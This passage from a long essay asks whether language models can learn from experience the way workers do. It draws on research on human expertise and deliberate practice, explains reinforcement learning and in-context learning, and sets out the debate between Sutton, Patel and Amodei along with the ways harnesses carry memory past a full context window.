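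Averaging people's results can make learning seem to slow down even when each person keeps halving the gap to their best performance at a steady rate. Suppose two people both start 10 minutes above their best times, and one halves the gap every two attempts while the other takes 20. Their average gap falls from 10 minutes to 5 in about five attempts, but takes another fifteen to fall to 2.5, because by then the fast learner has almost closed the gap and only the slow learner is still improving much. In *Refining the Law of Practice*, Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018) found that a "delayed" exponential, in which people improve slowly at first and then speed up, fitted best in a clear majority of the tasks they examined.

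The shape of the curve affects how much an employer gains from a worker's experience. Someone who halves the gap between their current and best performance every 20 attempts has closed 97 per cent of it after a hundred, and further practice on that task brings almost no improvement. But these curves mostly describe how quickly people do one small task in a laboratory. An office job is a mixture of tasks, and someone who has written a thousand newsletters may still have no experience of dealing with an angry client.

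### What practice adds

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon studied how strong players differ from weak ones. They showed a chess position for five seconds to a master, a good amateur and a beginner, and asked each to rebuild it from memory. When the positions came from the middle of real games and had about 25 pieces, the master placed around 16 correctly, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master did no better than the beginner.

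So the master did not have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon proposed that he saw the board as a handful of familiar groups, such as a castled king behind its pawns, where the beginner saw separate pieces. They called these groups chunks. Their experiment had only three participants, but others have repeated it many times with the same general result. Stronger players do keep a slight advantage even on random boards.

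An experiment on memory for numbers gave a similar result. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) describes a college student of ordinary ability who practised repeating strings of random digits for more than 200 hours and went from 7 digits to 79. He was a runner and had learned to hear the digits as race times. When the experimenters gave him letters instead, he could repeat only about six.

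Both cases support the idea that practice builds up a large stock of specific patterns, as Dreyfus and Dreyfus supposed, and that these patterns are of little use outside their field. But neither case shows that the patterns have to come from performance. Chess players also study a great deal on their own, and Neil Charness and colleagues found that hours of solitary study were the best predictor of tournament results. Once they had controlled for study, the number of games played made no reliable difference.

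### The violinists

Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer (1993) began the most influential work on practice by asking violin students at a music academy in West Berlin to estimate how much they had practised alone in each year of their lives. *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* reports that by the age of 20, the best students had accumulated more than 10,000 hours on average, the good ones about 7,800 and the least accomplished about 4,600. The researchers concluded that practice could largely account for differences in ultimate performance, and thought body size was about the only inborn advantage their theory had to allow for.

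Deliberate practice is a specific kind of practice with four elements, as Ericsson and Harwell (2019) restate it in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*. A qualified teacher assesses the individual student. The student has a clear goal in mind, such as how a musical passage should sound. The exercise gives immediate feedback on each attempt. The student can then try again repeatedly, correcting mistakes.

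In *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, Macnamara and Maitra (2019) repeated the violin study but did not reproduce its central result. The best and the good violinists had both practised for about 11,000 hours by age 20, while the less accomplished had practised for about 6,000, according to the news report *Researchers suggest amount of practice is not what differentiates great musicians* (2019). Practice still explained 26 per cent of the variance in performance, compared with 48 per cent in the original study, according to Inside the Arts' *Revisiting Deliberate Practice* (2019).

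Variance measures how widely people's results spread around the average. The share of variance that practice explains is the square of the correlation between practice and performance, so a correlation of 0.5 means practice explains 25 per cent. The rest comes from other causes and measurement error.

Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, combined the results of 88 studies with 11,135 participants. They later corrected their figures slightly, and Hambrick and colleagues give the corrected ones:

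| Field | Participants | Variance explained, 2014 | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 1,291 | 26% | 24% |
| Music | 1,259 | 21% | 23% |
| Sports | 2,633 | 18% | 20% |
| Education | 5,631 | 4% | 5% |
| Professions | 321 | under 1% | 1% |
| All fields | 11,135 | 12% | 14% |

The figure for professions is the weakest in the table because it comes from only seven results and 321 people, so it counts less against the first step of the argument than it appears to. In education, which has by far the most participants, practice also explains only about 5 per cent of the variance. In games, music and sports, it explains a good deal more, though no more than about a quarter. Chess masters at a club in Buenos Aires reported needing between 3,016 and 23,608 hours of practice to reach that level.

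Even the larger shares may overstate the effect of practice, because they come from correlations. People give up what they are bad at, so talent may lead to more practice. People may also misremember how much they practised. Practice explained 20 per cent of the variance in studies that interviewed people about their past and only 5 per cent in those that kept a log at the time, although that may partly reflect which fields used logs.

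Ericsson and Harwell replied that the 2014 analysis had counted activities that were not deliberate practice at all, including lectures for nurses and hours spent watching sport on television. They kept 14 studies in which people had practised alone to improve, with or without a teacher. In these, practice and performance had a correlation of 0.54, which gives 29 per cent. They then corrected for unreliable measurement, which makes any correlation look weaker than it is:

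corrected r = r / √(reliability of practice measure × reliability of performance measure)

With reliabilities of 0.60 and 0.80, the correlation rises to 0.78 and the share of variance explained to 61 per cent. Hambrick and colleagues objected that Ericsson had previously put the reliability of practice estimates at between 0.7 and 0.8 or higher. With 0.80 for both measures, the share is 46 per cent. They also complained that Ericsson kept changing the definition of deliberate practice, and that in an earlier commentary he had rejected 87 of their 88 studies, including some he had cited as evidence for it. They have the better case on this point, because a theory is very hard to test if studies can be excluded after the results are in. But Ericsson was right that time spent watching television should not count as practice.

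This dispute has limited bearing on the argument about language models, because both sides were trying to explain differences between people, whereas the argument's first step is about how each person became skilled. Suppose every copywriter at an agency was hopeless on joining, has worked there for exactly a year, and is now good. Practice explains none of the differences between them, since they have all had the same amount, but it still explains why any of them can do the job. Hambrick and colleagues make this distinction and regard it as uncontroversial that some form of training is necessary for expertise.

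More awkwardly for the argument, Ericsson and Harwell classify simply doing one's job, as the work comes in, as "naïve practice", and they do not expect it to build much skill. The violinists became good in the practice room, doing exercises that a teacher had chosen. Such practice resembles the special training courses that Patel's editors never took.

### Years on the job

Working for longer does not necessarily make people better at their jobs. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care*, collected 62 evaluations that compared doctors' years in practice, or their age, with their knowledge or the quality of their care. In 32 of these, doctors with more experience did worse on every measure. In another 13 they did worse on some measures, and 13 found no relationship. Only one found that more experienced doctors did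 better on every measure.

All 12 studies of medical knowledge that Choudhry and colleagues reviewed found that doctors' knowledge declined with experience. Of the seven studies of patient outcomes, the one they considered strongest covered 39,007 people in hospital with heart attacks. It found that mortality rose by 0.5 per cent for each year since the doctor had graduated, though the margin of error included zero. One study of 454 doctors found that those with 6 to 15 years in practice gave the best care.

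These studies compare younger and older doctors at one point in time rather than following the same doctors through their careers, and the older doctors were taught different things in training. Many of the studies score doctors by whether they follow current guidelines, which favours recent graduates. A doctor might have become much better at calming frightened patients while still prescribing a drug that later trials discredited, and most of these studies would measure only the prescribing. The review therefore shows that decades of work do not by themselves keep a doctor's knowledge up to date, but it does not show that practice makes doctors worse.

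The amount of current work may matter more than years of experience. Harvard Medical School's *Study Links Physician Age Patient Mortality Risk* describes a 2017 study of hospital doctors in which those aged 60 and over had one additional death for every 77 patients, compared with doctors aged 40 and younger. Among doctors who treated large numbers of patients, age made no difference. In one study of pianists, older professionals had practised alone for an average of 57,739 hours, and young experts for 17,927. The older pianists who still practised regularly could match the young ones but not surpass them, and hours of practice in the last ten years predicted a pianist's performance better than the lifetime total. Ericsson and Harwell attribute this to the pianists mostly maintaining their skill after graduation, without a teacher to help them improve it.

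Feedback probably explains much of this variation. Ericsson and Harwell cite video recordings of children aged seven to nine practising an instrument alone. The children did not notice their mistakes, played the piece through a few times and hardly improved. Adults at work can also miss their mistakes when nobody tells them how things turned out. Daniel Kahneman, in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), contrasts anaesthetists, who see the effects of their decisions within minutes, with radiologists, who often never learn whether a diagnosis was correct.

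People also learn little from feedback when the same action succeeds one day and fails the next for reasons they cannot see. Consistent with this, Macnamara and colleagues found, as they had predicted, that practice explained more of the variance in performance in more predictable activities: 24 per cent in highly predictable ones such as running, 12 per cent in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4 per cent in unpredictable ones such as handling an emergency in the air.

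In some jobs, the early years of experience help. Steven Rivkin, Eric Hanushek and John Kain (2005) used the test scores of pupils in Texas to show that teachers get better in their first few years and improve little after that. But experience from previous jobs seems to carry over poorly. Chad Van Iddekinge and colleagues (2019) combined studies of work experience before hiring and found a correlation of only 0.06 with performance in the new job. Perhaps people had stopped improving long before they changed jobs, or perhaps much of what they had learned was about colleagues, clients and systems that they left behind.

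### How much of the first step survives

People become skilled through practice, if practice includes exercises and the study of cases. Nobody becomes a violinist or a chess master without it, as Ericsson's critics agree. The doubtful part of the first step is the phrase "in that work", because musicians and chess players do much of their learning outside performances and games. A musician can repeat a difficult passage twenty times in practice, and instruction spares learners many errors they would otherwise make.

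It is doubtful that differences in skill between people are largely due to practice. The share that practice explains depends on the field, how researchers define practice and how well they measure it. Ability accounts for some of the rest. Paul Sackett and colleagues (2022) put the correlation between tests of general cognitive ability and performance at work at 0.31, which means the tests account for about a tenth of the variance in performance. These tests also reflect schooling, so that tenth is not due to talent alone.

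The narrower claim that people improve by doing a job when feedback is prompt and informative is easier to defend. They improve fastest near the beginning, and part of what they gain is a stock of patterns that they would struggle to write down. Patel's editors fit this description well, since their employer told them what he liked and they could watch how the audience reacted. A radiologist who never hears what happened to her patients does not fit it, and a model that failed to learn from such work would be at no disadvantage compared with her.

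## Whether a model's training is a form of experience

Violinists do most of their learning in the practice room, before they perform. A developer could say that a language model also learns through practice, doing far more exercises than any employee and stopping only when it starts work. If so, the second step of the argument, that released models do not learn from their work as people do, could be true but matter little. Contrary to the third step, practice before release might make up for the lack of practice afterwards.

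### Many attempts and a score

Reinforcement learning is easiest on tasks that a program can check, such as repairing faulty code or finding a number that solves an equation. For a piece of faulty code, the training goes roughly like this:

1. The model writes several repairs, say eight. They differ because it picks each token partly at random.
2. A program tests each repair and scores it 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't.
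3. The training software subtracts the group's average from each score. If two of the eight work, the average is 0.25, so those two get +0.75 and the other six get −0.25.
4. The software adjusts the weights to make the repairs with positive numbers more likely and the others less likely.

In one common version, the adjustment is

Δθ = η · Σ (rᵢ − r̄) · ∇ log p(aᵢ)

Here aᵢ is an attempt, rᵢ is its score, and r̄ is the group's average score. The term ∇ log p(aᵢ) is the direction to move the weights to make that attempt more likely, and η sets the size of the step. The software repeats this over a great many tasks.

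If all eight attempts fail, every number in the third step is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will fail all eight more than 99 per cent of the time. A network with random weights would write gibberish and never succeed, so developers start from a model that has already learned to predict text.

The method also makes poor use of each attempt. A repair may run to tens of thousands of tokens, and the adjustment pushes all of them equally, including any foolish detour on the way to a correct answer. The software separates the useful steps from the harmless ones only over many attempts. Patel, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), points out how little information a pass or fail provides. It carries at most one bit, and about 0.08 bits on average if the model passes one time in a hundred. A client who tells a copywriter that the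 opening sounds like a bank but the rest is fine provides much more information.

This is still learning from experience, because the model acts and its weights change in response to the result so that it does better later.

### The violin student and the model

Training differs most obviously from human practice in the number of attempts. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program from DeepMind, began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. A mathematician who finished one proof an hour, day and night, would need over 11,000 years to do as many.

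Model training resembles human practice in one way, in that further gains get harder to make. Anthropic's chief executive said in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei* (2026) that scores on mathematics contests and many other tasks rise in proportion to the logarithm of training time. If training for ten times as long adds ten points, adding ten more requires another tenfold increase.

A violin student hears every wrong note as she plays it, whereas the model in the example gets one score at the end. Reinforcement learning has a way to give feedback sooner. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton described a chess program that keeps an estimate of its chance of winning. When it captures a piece, the estimate goes up, and the rise immediately reinforces the capture. He thought a company founder does something similar when a good month makes success in ten years look more likely. But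 the program must first learn to make such estimates, and they are harder to get right for a newsletter than for a chess position.

Developers and their contractors choose a model's exercises, much as a teacher chooses a music student's. Patel quotes the researcher Beren Millidge on the billions of dollars that companies spend on doctors and other experts, who write questions and example answers aimed at particular abilities. This is close to the deliberate practice that Ericsson thought much more useful than simply doing one's job. If a music student's training at a conservatoire counts as experience, we can't dismiss a model's training just because somebody else designed the exercises.

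Unlike the violinist, who can practise a passage after playing it badly in a concert, the copywriter's model cannot practise after making a mistake. Its developer will not train it on that mistake either, having never heard of the copywriter's client.

### Silver and Sutton's "era of experience"

Some leading researchers in reinforcement learning think that present training falls well short of experience. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, was once Sutton's student. Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), argue that AI systems have taken most of what they can from human writing, and that the next ones will learn mainly from data they generate by acting. They expect such systems to differ from today's in four ways, which are easier to picture with a system that writes newsletters:

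| Feature | What it would mean for newsletters | Language model training now |
|---|---|---|
| Long streams of experience | The system works for one client for years and carries over what it learns | Separate tasks, each with an end |
| Grounded action | It sends the newsletters and sees what readers do | The model runs code and operates a computer, mostly in practice environments |
| Grounded reward | Replies, sales and cancellations determine its score | Tests score code and mathematics, while judges' opinions score much of the writing |
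| Reasoning not confined to human thought | It finds its own ways of predicting readers' reactions | The model reasons in language it learned from people, though training can change how it does so |

A reward is "grounded" if it is based on an action's actual consequences. In Silver and Sutton's example, a person who eats a cake and says it was good supplies a grounded reward, but an expert who only reads the recipe and predicts that the cake will be good does not. A system that trains on experts' predictions cannot discover a recipe that the experts would underrate.

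They make a similar point about reasoning. A system that had learned to imitate human thought 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each stage by testing their ideas against the world. This is a good argument for letting systems run experiments, though most jobs do not require replacing an established scientific theory.

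Coding already has a modest grounded reward, which is whether a program runs. Newsletters could have one if the agency recorded which issues lost subscribers. But a client might send out fifty newsletters a year, and readers cancel for many reasons unrelated to the prose, so a system that needs thousands of attempts would learn little before the client left.

Silver and Sutton define reinforcement learning as learning to achieve a goal by trial and error. A footnote allows the learner to adapt "by any means", including within the context window, so a model with fixed weights could qualify as a reinforcement learner. Sutton took a stricter view in 2026. When an interviewer suggested that today's assistants remember facts about their users and learn in context, he replied that their weights never change. The footnote's broader definition seems better because it leaves open how much a model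 with fixed weights can learn.

### Whether predicting text is only imitation

Pretraining is the other large part of a model's training, and Sutton thinks it is the wrong place to start. He told Patel that learning from experience means doing things and seeing what happens. In pretraining, a model is shown a situation and then what a person wrote in it. "Tokens come at you," he said, "and if you predict them, you don't influence them." The model therefore has no goal in his sense, and without a goal no answer is better than another. He concluded that such a model has no real knowledge for later learning to build on, because it has nothing to check its beliefs against.

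Patel objected that a model makes predictions and changes when they turn out wrong. Sutton answered that it predicts what a person would say, not how the world would respond if the model said it. This is right about pretraining. Suppose a letter in the training data begins with "Hi", but the model gave a higher probability to "Dear". The software adjusts the model to make "Hi" more likely and continues with the real letter, so training provides no information about how the recipient would have responded to "Dear".

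But a lot of text describes what happened when somebody did something. To predict the end of the sentence "We raised the price by a third, and half our subscribers left" well, a model needs some grasp of what price rises do. When a person is giving an accurate report, predicting what they will say is nearly the same as predicting what will happen.

People also rely heavily on reports and examples. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out from first principles how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare it safely. Each generation copies its elders and makes small changes. Sutton accepted this but called it a small addition to trial and error, which people share with other animals. He said that someone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. His view is more plausible for walking and seeing than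 for tax law, which accountants learn mostly from books and colleagues.

Learning from other people's experience does have limits. If doctors give a strong drug mainly to their sickest patients, the records may show that people who take it die more often, and a learner that only reads the records could conclude that the drug kills. A learner that could choose who receives the drug would find out whether it does. Text contains reports of such experiments, but only of those that somebody ran and wrote up. Some knowledge may never have been written down at all, such as an editor's sense of when a sentence drags.

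Reinforcement learning after pretraining supplies what Sutton says is missing, at least for some tasks. When Patel interviewed him, a model had already reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Patel asked why it did not have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton granted that a system looking for a proof can have a goal, but he thought mathematics was a special case because its rules are known in advance, whereas the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned. The distinction is fair, but much office work, such as work on spreadsheets, falls somewhere between mathematics and physical action.

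Patel later argued that imitation is a kind of reinforcement learning in which each episode lasts one token. This stretches the term, because the model's prediction does not affect what text comes next. His stronger claim is that imitation makes learning from consequences possible. A model that could not write code at all would never pass a test and so would never learn from one. AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, began with human games and still became superhuman. AlphaZero began with none and was better, which shows that starting with human data can be reasonable even if the data later proves unnecessary.

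Sutton does not deny that one can start from human knowledge, but he objects to it on the basis of his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that methods that make good use of growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that build in what people know. In his experience, researchers who start from human knowledge get attached to it. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, accuses him of essentialism, saying that he names something language models supposedly cannot do and is unmoved by examples of them doing it. That is a little harsh, but Sutton did tell Patel that language models would not be surprised by anything, just after Patel had described a model that noticed its approach to a problem was failing and tried another.

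By 2026 the disagreement had narrowed. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed had founded a company, Oak Lab, to build systems that never stop learning. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Javed said that developers could do as much pretraining as they liked. He objected only to the model's weights no longer changing once it is in use.

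### A world bigger than the learner

Sutton and Javed want learning to continue mainly because of what they call the big world hypothesis. They hold that the world is vastly more complex than any learner in it, partly because it contains other learners. Two equally complex systems cannot hold complete models of each other, let alone of everything else. So a learner has to rely on approximations, and it does best if it keeps adjusting them to the part of the world it is in.

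Sutton applied this to jobs in his conversation with Patel. He said people become useful at work because they meet particular colleagues and clients, and nobody could have taught them all of that in advance. He and Javed also reject the idea that developers could fill the gap with synthetic data, which is text or exercises generated by a program. Javed gave the example of a drone that steers by echoes, as a bat does. Someone would already have to understand the problem to generate the right data, but a drone that learned from its own flights wouldn't need that expert.

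Their interviewer, Sonya Huang, answered that some companies had trained self-driving cars mostly in simulation, with further training for the real road, and that this had worked well. Javed asked how many engineers it had taken to build the simulator and keep correcting it. In asking this, he conceded that practice in an artificial world can work and shifted his objection to its cost. An agency with one fussy client can't afford the engineers that a car company can.

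The hypothesis conflates two reasons why a model might lack knowledge. The model may be too small to hold it, or the knowledge may not have existed or been available when the model was trained. A client's taste in sentences would fit into a page or two, so even a model far smaller than the world has room for it. The model lacks this knowledge because the agency signed the client in October and the training data ends in June. This does show that a system needs to take in new information after release.

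It also does not follow that the new knowledge has to go into the weights. Javed told Sequoia Capital that some of it could sit in the context, but that a system must also be able to revise what it learned long ago. He cited people who lose the internal sense of where their limbs are. At first they cannot walk, but they relearn over two or three years by watching their feet. A copywriter probably never has to relearn her job so thoroughly, though a lawyer might after a large enough change in the law.

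Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, turned the idea into mathematics. They treat the learner as a small program running inside a much larger computation, which is its world. However big the learner is, the world that contains it is bigger. They then define a quantity called interactivity, which in their experiments comes to roughly

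interactivity = prediction error if learning stops − prediction error if learning continues

A learner does well on this measure by seeking experiences that it cannot yet predict but can learn to predict. In this setting, a learner that stops learning is never the best.

A learner that has stopped learning gets zero because of what the formula measures, so this result doesn't prove that workers must keep learning. A copywriter who invented a new house style every week would have high interactivity but would soon lose her job. The experiments are more informative. In a synthetic test, deep nonlinear networks, the broad family that includes language models, had difficulty maintaining their interactivity, while simpler linear networks did better as they grew. So ordinary networks may have trouble with continued learning even when it is the goal.

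### Patel's dilemma

In his December 2025 essay, Patel argued that the training exercises AI companies are paying for are pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that human-level AI is not close if they won't. He took human-level AI to mean, roughly, systems that could fully automate 95 per cent of knowledge work.

Companies could have good reasons to build in skills even if they expected models to learn on the job soon. If a spreadsheet training exercise costs a million dollars to build and run, and a model that had to learn spreadsheets at work would need five dollars of computing and corrections per customer, the exercise is cheaper once there are more than 200,000 customers. It is also worth having if on-the-job learning is two years away and customers already want models that can use spreadsheets.

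Patel anticipated this reply and accepted it for common tools, but he answered that most jobs depend heavily on skills specific to one company, such as how one laboratory prepares its slides. For those skills there is only one customer, so the saving disappears. Another difficulty with the reply is that software can be copied. If one copy learned spreadsheets on the job, the developer might pass the skill to all the others, so a skill could be taught only once without being taught before release. The first customer would still have to put up with the mistakes.

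Amodei gave a different reason for the exercises. He told Patel that Anthropic uses them to help models generalize, not to teach every skill one by one. GPT-2, which was trained on a broad sample of the internet, handled new kinds of text well, whereas GPT-1, an earlier OpenAI model trained on a narrow range of text, did not. Amodei also remembered giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, a crude form of linear regression that nobody had taught it. He expects broad reinforcement learning to have the same effect, so that a model that has practised on enough software can work with a program it has never seen. On this view, the exercises make a model able to learn at work, so the first half of the dilemma fails.

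Experiments are needed to determine whether the exercises do this, and Patel had some reason for doubt. If companies already had models that picked up new software quickly, they would probably need fewer exercises for particular programs. But their spending shows at most what they believed in 2025, and it may not show even that, since companies often pay for a second plan in case the first fails.

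The other half of the dilemma assumes that human-level work requires learning on the job, which the wider argument has to establish. Patel also considered a way around the dilemma, in which models that can't learn on the job might still do AI research well enough to discover how to give their successors that ability. He compared this to a shopkeeper who loses money on every sale and hopes to make it up in volume, because models lacking a basic ability that children have would need to find a method that researchers have sought for decades.

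A reader replied under the essay that the models would only need to speed up ordinary research, not have a sudden insight. If the problem would take people another ten or twenty years, faster coding and experiments might reduce that to a few years. This seems reasonable, since a researcher with a poor memory can still discover how memory works, particularly if she keeps good records.

The same reader suggested that a company's models could learn together. Suppose a model needs a thousand times as much experience as a person to learn a job. If ten thousand copies do the job and the developer trains on all their attempts, they gather that experience in a tenth of the time the person needs. This could work for bookkeeping, which is similar across thousands of firms. The reader admitted that it could not work for winning a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different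 wars. The copywriter's client presents the same problem on a smaller scale, because she is one person and won't read a thousand newsletters.

### How much a child hears and how much a model reads

The assumption that models need far more experience than people is easiest to check for language. Children learn to speak from 100 million words or fewer. Current models typically train on trillions, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026). Even one trillion words is at least 10,000 times what a child learns from, and would take about 19,000 years to hear at 150 words a minute for 16 hours a day.

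Since 2023, a competition called the BabyLM Challenge has invited researchers to train models on human amounts of text. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) gives the standard limits as 10 million or 100 million words. A model may go through the text up to ten times, with no limit on computing power.

In the first round, the best small models beat leading large language models on tests of grammar and language understanding. Wilcox and colleagues (2025) conclude that models can learn robust generalizations about language from a human-scale amount of text, though not yet by methods that resemble a child's. Ordering the text from easy to hard helped less than better network designs and more passes through the text. In the 2025 round, the winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word class learned by guessing hidden words from the words on both sides, and the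 choice of hidden words changed during training. Children presumably do not learn this way, and they do not have everything they hear repeated ten times.

The 2026 round also compares models with people more directly. According to *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), the organizers test whether the words a model predicts poorly are those that slow human readers, and whether it learns words in about the same order as children. The gap remains, and *The BabyVLM Workshop* (NeurIPS, 2026) announces a new competition to narrow it for models that learn from images as well as text.

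These results make the ratio of 10,000 to one look less damning. A model can learn grammar from fewer than a trillion words, and much of the remaining text teaches it about subjects few children learn, such as medicine, case law, baseball and samurai history. However, a child also learns by seeing and handling things, and from the replies she gets when she speaks.

A person also starts with a brain that evolution has shaped, while a model starts with random weights. Amodei suggests that training falls somewhere between evolution and a person's own learning, which would make it unfair to compare training with childhood alone. The human genome would fit in less than a gigabyte, so evolution cannot have passed on many facts, but it could have passed on a good way of learning, which is what Sutton and Patel think the models lack.

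Either way, the figures describe how much data it takes to produce a competent system from scratch. An employer wants to know how much a competent system needs to learn one more thing, which can be a very different amount. The copywriter's model wrote shorter sentences after a single remark, whereas a network with random weights would need millions of words before it could write a sentence at all.

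## Learning from the context window and from written notes

The copywriter's remark led the model to write shorter sentences but did not change its weights. While its weights stay fixed, a model can learn only through changes in the text it reads. How much it can learn this way depends on what it can work out from a few examples, and on how much of Monday's text it is still given on Friday.

### GPT-3

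Before 2020, a developer who wanted a language model to do a new task usually had to train it further on thousands of examples. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, instead put examples into the context window, typically 10 to 100, followed by a new case for the model to complete. They called this in-context learning. Their model, OpenAI's GPT-3, answered 64.3 per cent of a set of trivia questions correctly with only an instruction, 68.0 per cent with one example and 71.2 per cent with several. The examples helped larger models more than smaller ones. But even with several examples, GPT-3 did little better than chance at some comparisons, such as judging whether a word means the same thing in two sentences.

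Brown and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-3 was learning new tasks from the examples or recognizing tasks it had met in training. They suspected that the answer varied by task. GPT-3 must have learned to translate during training, since a handful of examples can't teach a language, but it probably learned to unscramble words from the examples. They added that it isn't clear how much people learn from scratch either.

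### Three corrected headlines

Suppose that the copywriter's client has a rule for headlines and has never stated it. She pastes three of the client's corrections into the context window:

| Draft | Client's version |
|---|---|
| Spring sale starts Monday | Monday: spring sale starts |
| Shop closes early Friday | Friday: shop closes early |
| Our baker wins gold | Our baker wins gold |

She then asks for the client's version of "Sunday market returns downtown". After two corrections, the rule could be to move the last word to the front, which would give "Downtown: Sunday market returns", or to move the day to the front, which would give "Sunday: market returns downtown". The baker headline rules out the first, because the client left its last word where it was.

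Probability theory says how much each correction should count:

new odds = old odds × p(correction if the day rule is true) / p(correction if the last-word rule is true)

Suppose the day rule seems three times as likely as the last-word rule at the start, because writers often put dates first. Both rules predict the first two corrections equally well, so the odds stay at 3 to 1. If the third correction has a probability of 0.99 under the day rule and 0.01 under the last-word rule, the odds rise to 297 to 1.

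*Context Collapse* (2026) reviews competing accounts of in-context learning. According to one, a model's predictions approximate this calculation, although the model contains no list of the rules. Pretraining supplies the starting odds. A rule that hardly anyone has used would start with very low odds, so three corrections might not be enough to establish it.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, traced how a real model does something similar. They gave the open model Llama3-70B two complete triples of random tokens and a third with its last token missing. With ordinary words, the prompt might be "lamp river lamp", "nine tall nine", "grass blue", and the right continuation would be "grass". The model gave the right continuation 95 per cent of the time. Because the tokens were random, knowing which words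 usually go together would not have helped.

The model did this with attention heads, components that pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. Heads in the early layers marked each token by its role, so that "lamp" and "nine" were both marked as the repeated item. Heads in the middle layers predicted which role came next, and heads in later layers retrieved the word with that role in the unfinished triple. Yang and colleagues checked this by copying internal values from one run into another and seeing whether the answer changed as they expected. The model could therefore apply a pattern to words it had never seen in that pattern, but the pattern itself was very unlikely to be new to it, because repetition is common in text.

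### Whether reading examples amounts to training

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, proposed that attention over examples works like a hidden round of training. A little arithmetic shows how it could. Suppose the rule is "multiply by three" and the examples are 1 → 3 and 2 → 6. A program predicts w·x for an input x, and w starts at 0. Training would change w by gradient descent, the usual procedure for reducing errors. With a step size of 0.2, one step gives

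w = 0 + 0.2 × (3×1 + 6×2) = 3

For a new input of 4, the program now predicts 12. A simplified attention layer can reach 12 while w stays at 0. It multiplies each example's answer by the product of the old and new inputs, and adds up the results:

0.2 × (3×(1×4) + 6×(2×4)) = 12

This example gives the right answer after one step because the step size is 0.2. With any other step size, the two calculations would still give the same answer, but it would be wrong.

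Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that simplified attention with suitable weights matches one step of gradient descent exactly. They also found a more general equivalence. Let a be what an attention layer passes on without the examples, a′ what it passes on with them, and W the weights of the next layer. Then

W·a′ = (W + ΔW)·a, where ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / |a|²

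Reading the examples therefore has the same effect on the output as removing them and adding ΔW to the weights, though W never actually changes. As Dherin and colleagues acknowledge, the equation holds for any text and even for a network with random weights, so it can't by itself show that a model has learned anything useful.

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) doubted that ordinary language models learn from their context by gradient descent. Earlier proofs had relied on hand-picked weights, more than 99.99 per cent of which would have to be zero in some parts of the network. Real models have far fewer zeros. A step of gradient descent on a whole batch of examples also gives the same result whatever their order, but a language model's answer depends on the order in which it reads them. When Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B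 eight examples in ten different orders, the order affected the model differently from copies they had trained on the examples. This objection doesn't apply to the general equation from Dherin and colleagues, in which each token adds its own change in turn, but that equation is so general that it is true of nearly everything. Attention can carry out a step of training, but nobody has shown that this happens when a commercial model reads a client's corrections.

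Other evidence supports recognition. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled different attention heads in 12 models and measured how well the models still learned from ten examples. Accuracy fell most when they disabled the heads that produce a "function vector", a compact code for the task. Earlier work had found that adding such a code to a model's computation makes the model do the task without examples. In models with more than a billion weights, disabling heads that only find and copy repeated text did about as little harm as disabling heads at random. The largest model had seven billion weights, which is small by current standards. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) cites a 2022 finding that the correctness of the answers in the examples matters less than one would expect, which suggests that models use the examples mostly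 to identify the task.

If so, a model should easily pick up a client's taste when it resembles tastes in the training data, as most clients' tastes probably do.

### When the window fills

GPT-3's context window held 2,048 tokens, and Anthropic's current models hold almost 500 times as many. Transformer reported in early 2026 that several companies offered between one and two million. Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model that runs on a single graphics card, has room for 524,288. A long job will still outgrow any of these windows, and harnesses have several ways to carry text past the limit:

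| Method | What it keeps | Who chooses | What the model can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compaction | A summary, often with the latest messages | Usually the model, when the window fills | Anything the summary omits |
| Retrieval | A searchable store of past text | A search program, when a question comes up | Anything the search fails to find |
| Notes | Facts and preferences | The model as it works, and any user who edits the file | Whatever seemed unimportant at the time |
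| Skill files | Procedures, sometimes with code | Whoever writes the file | Cases that the procedure does not cover |
| Playbooks | Many short lessons from past tasks | The model, under fixed rules for editing | Lessons that it never drew or later removed |

*KVMem* (2026) points out that compaction has to choose what matters before anyone knows what the next question will be. Suppose the copywriter removed a photograph from a newsletter because its licence had expired. The summary might include only the words "photograph removed", which would also fit if she had removed it because it was ugly. The model could not tell from this whether it may use the photograph next month.

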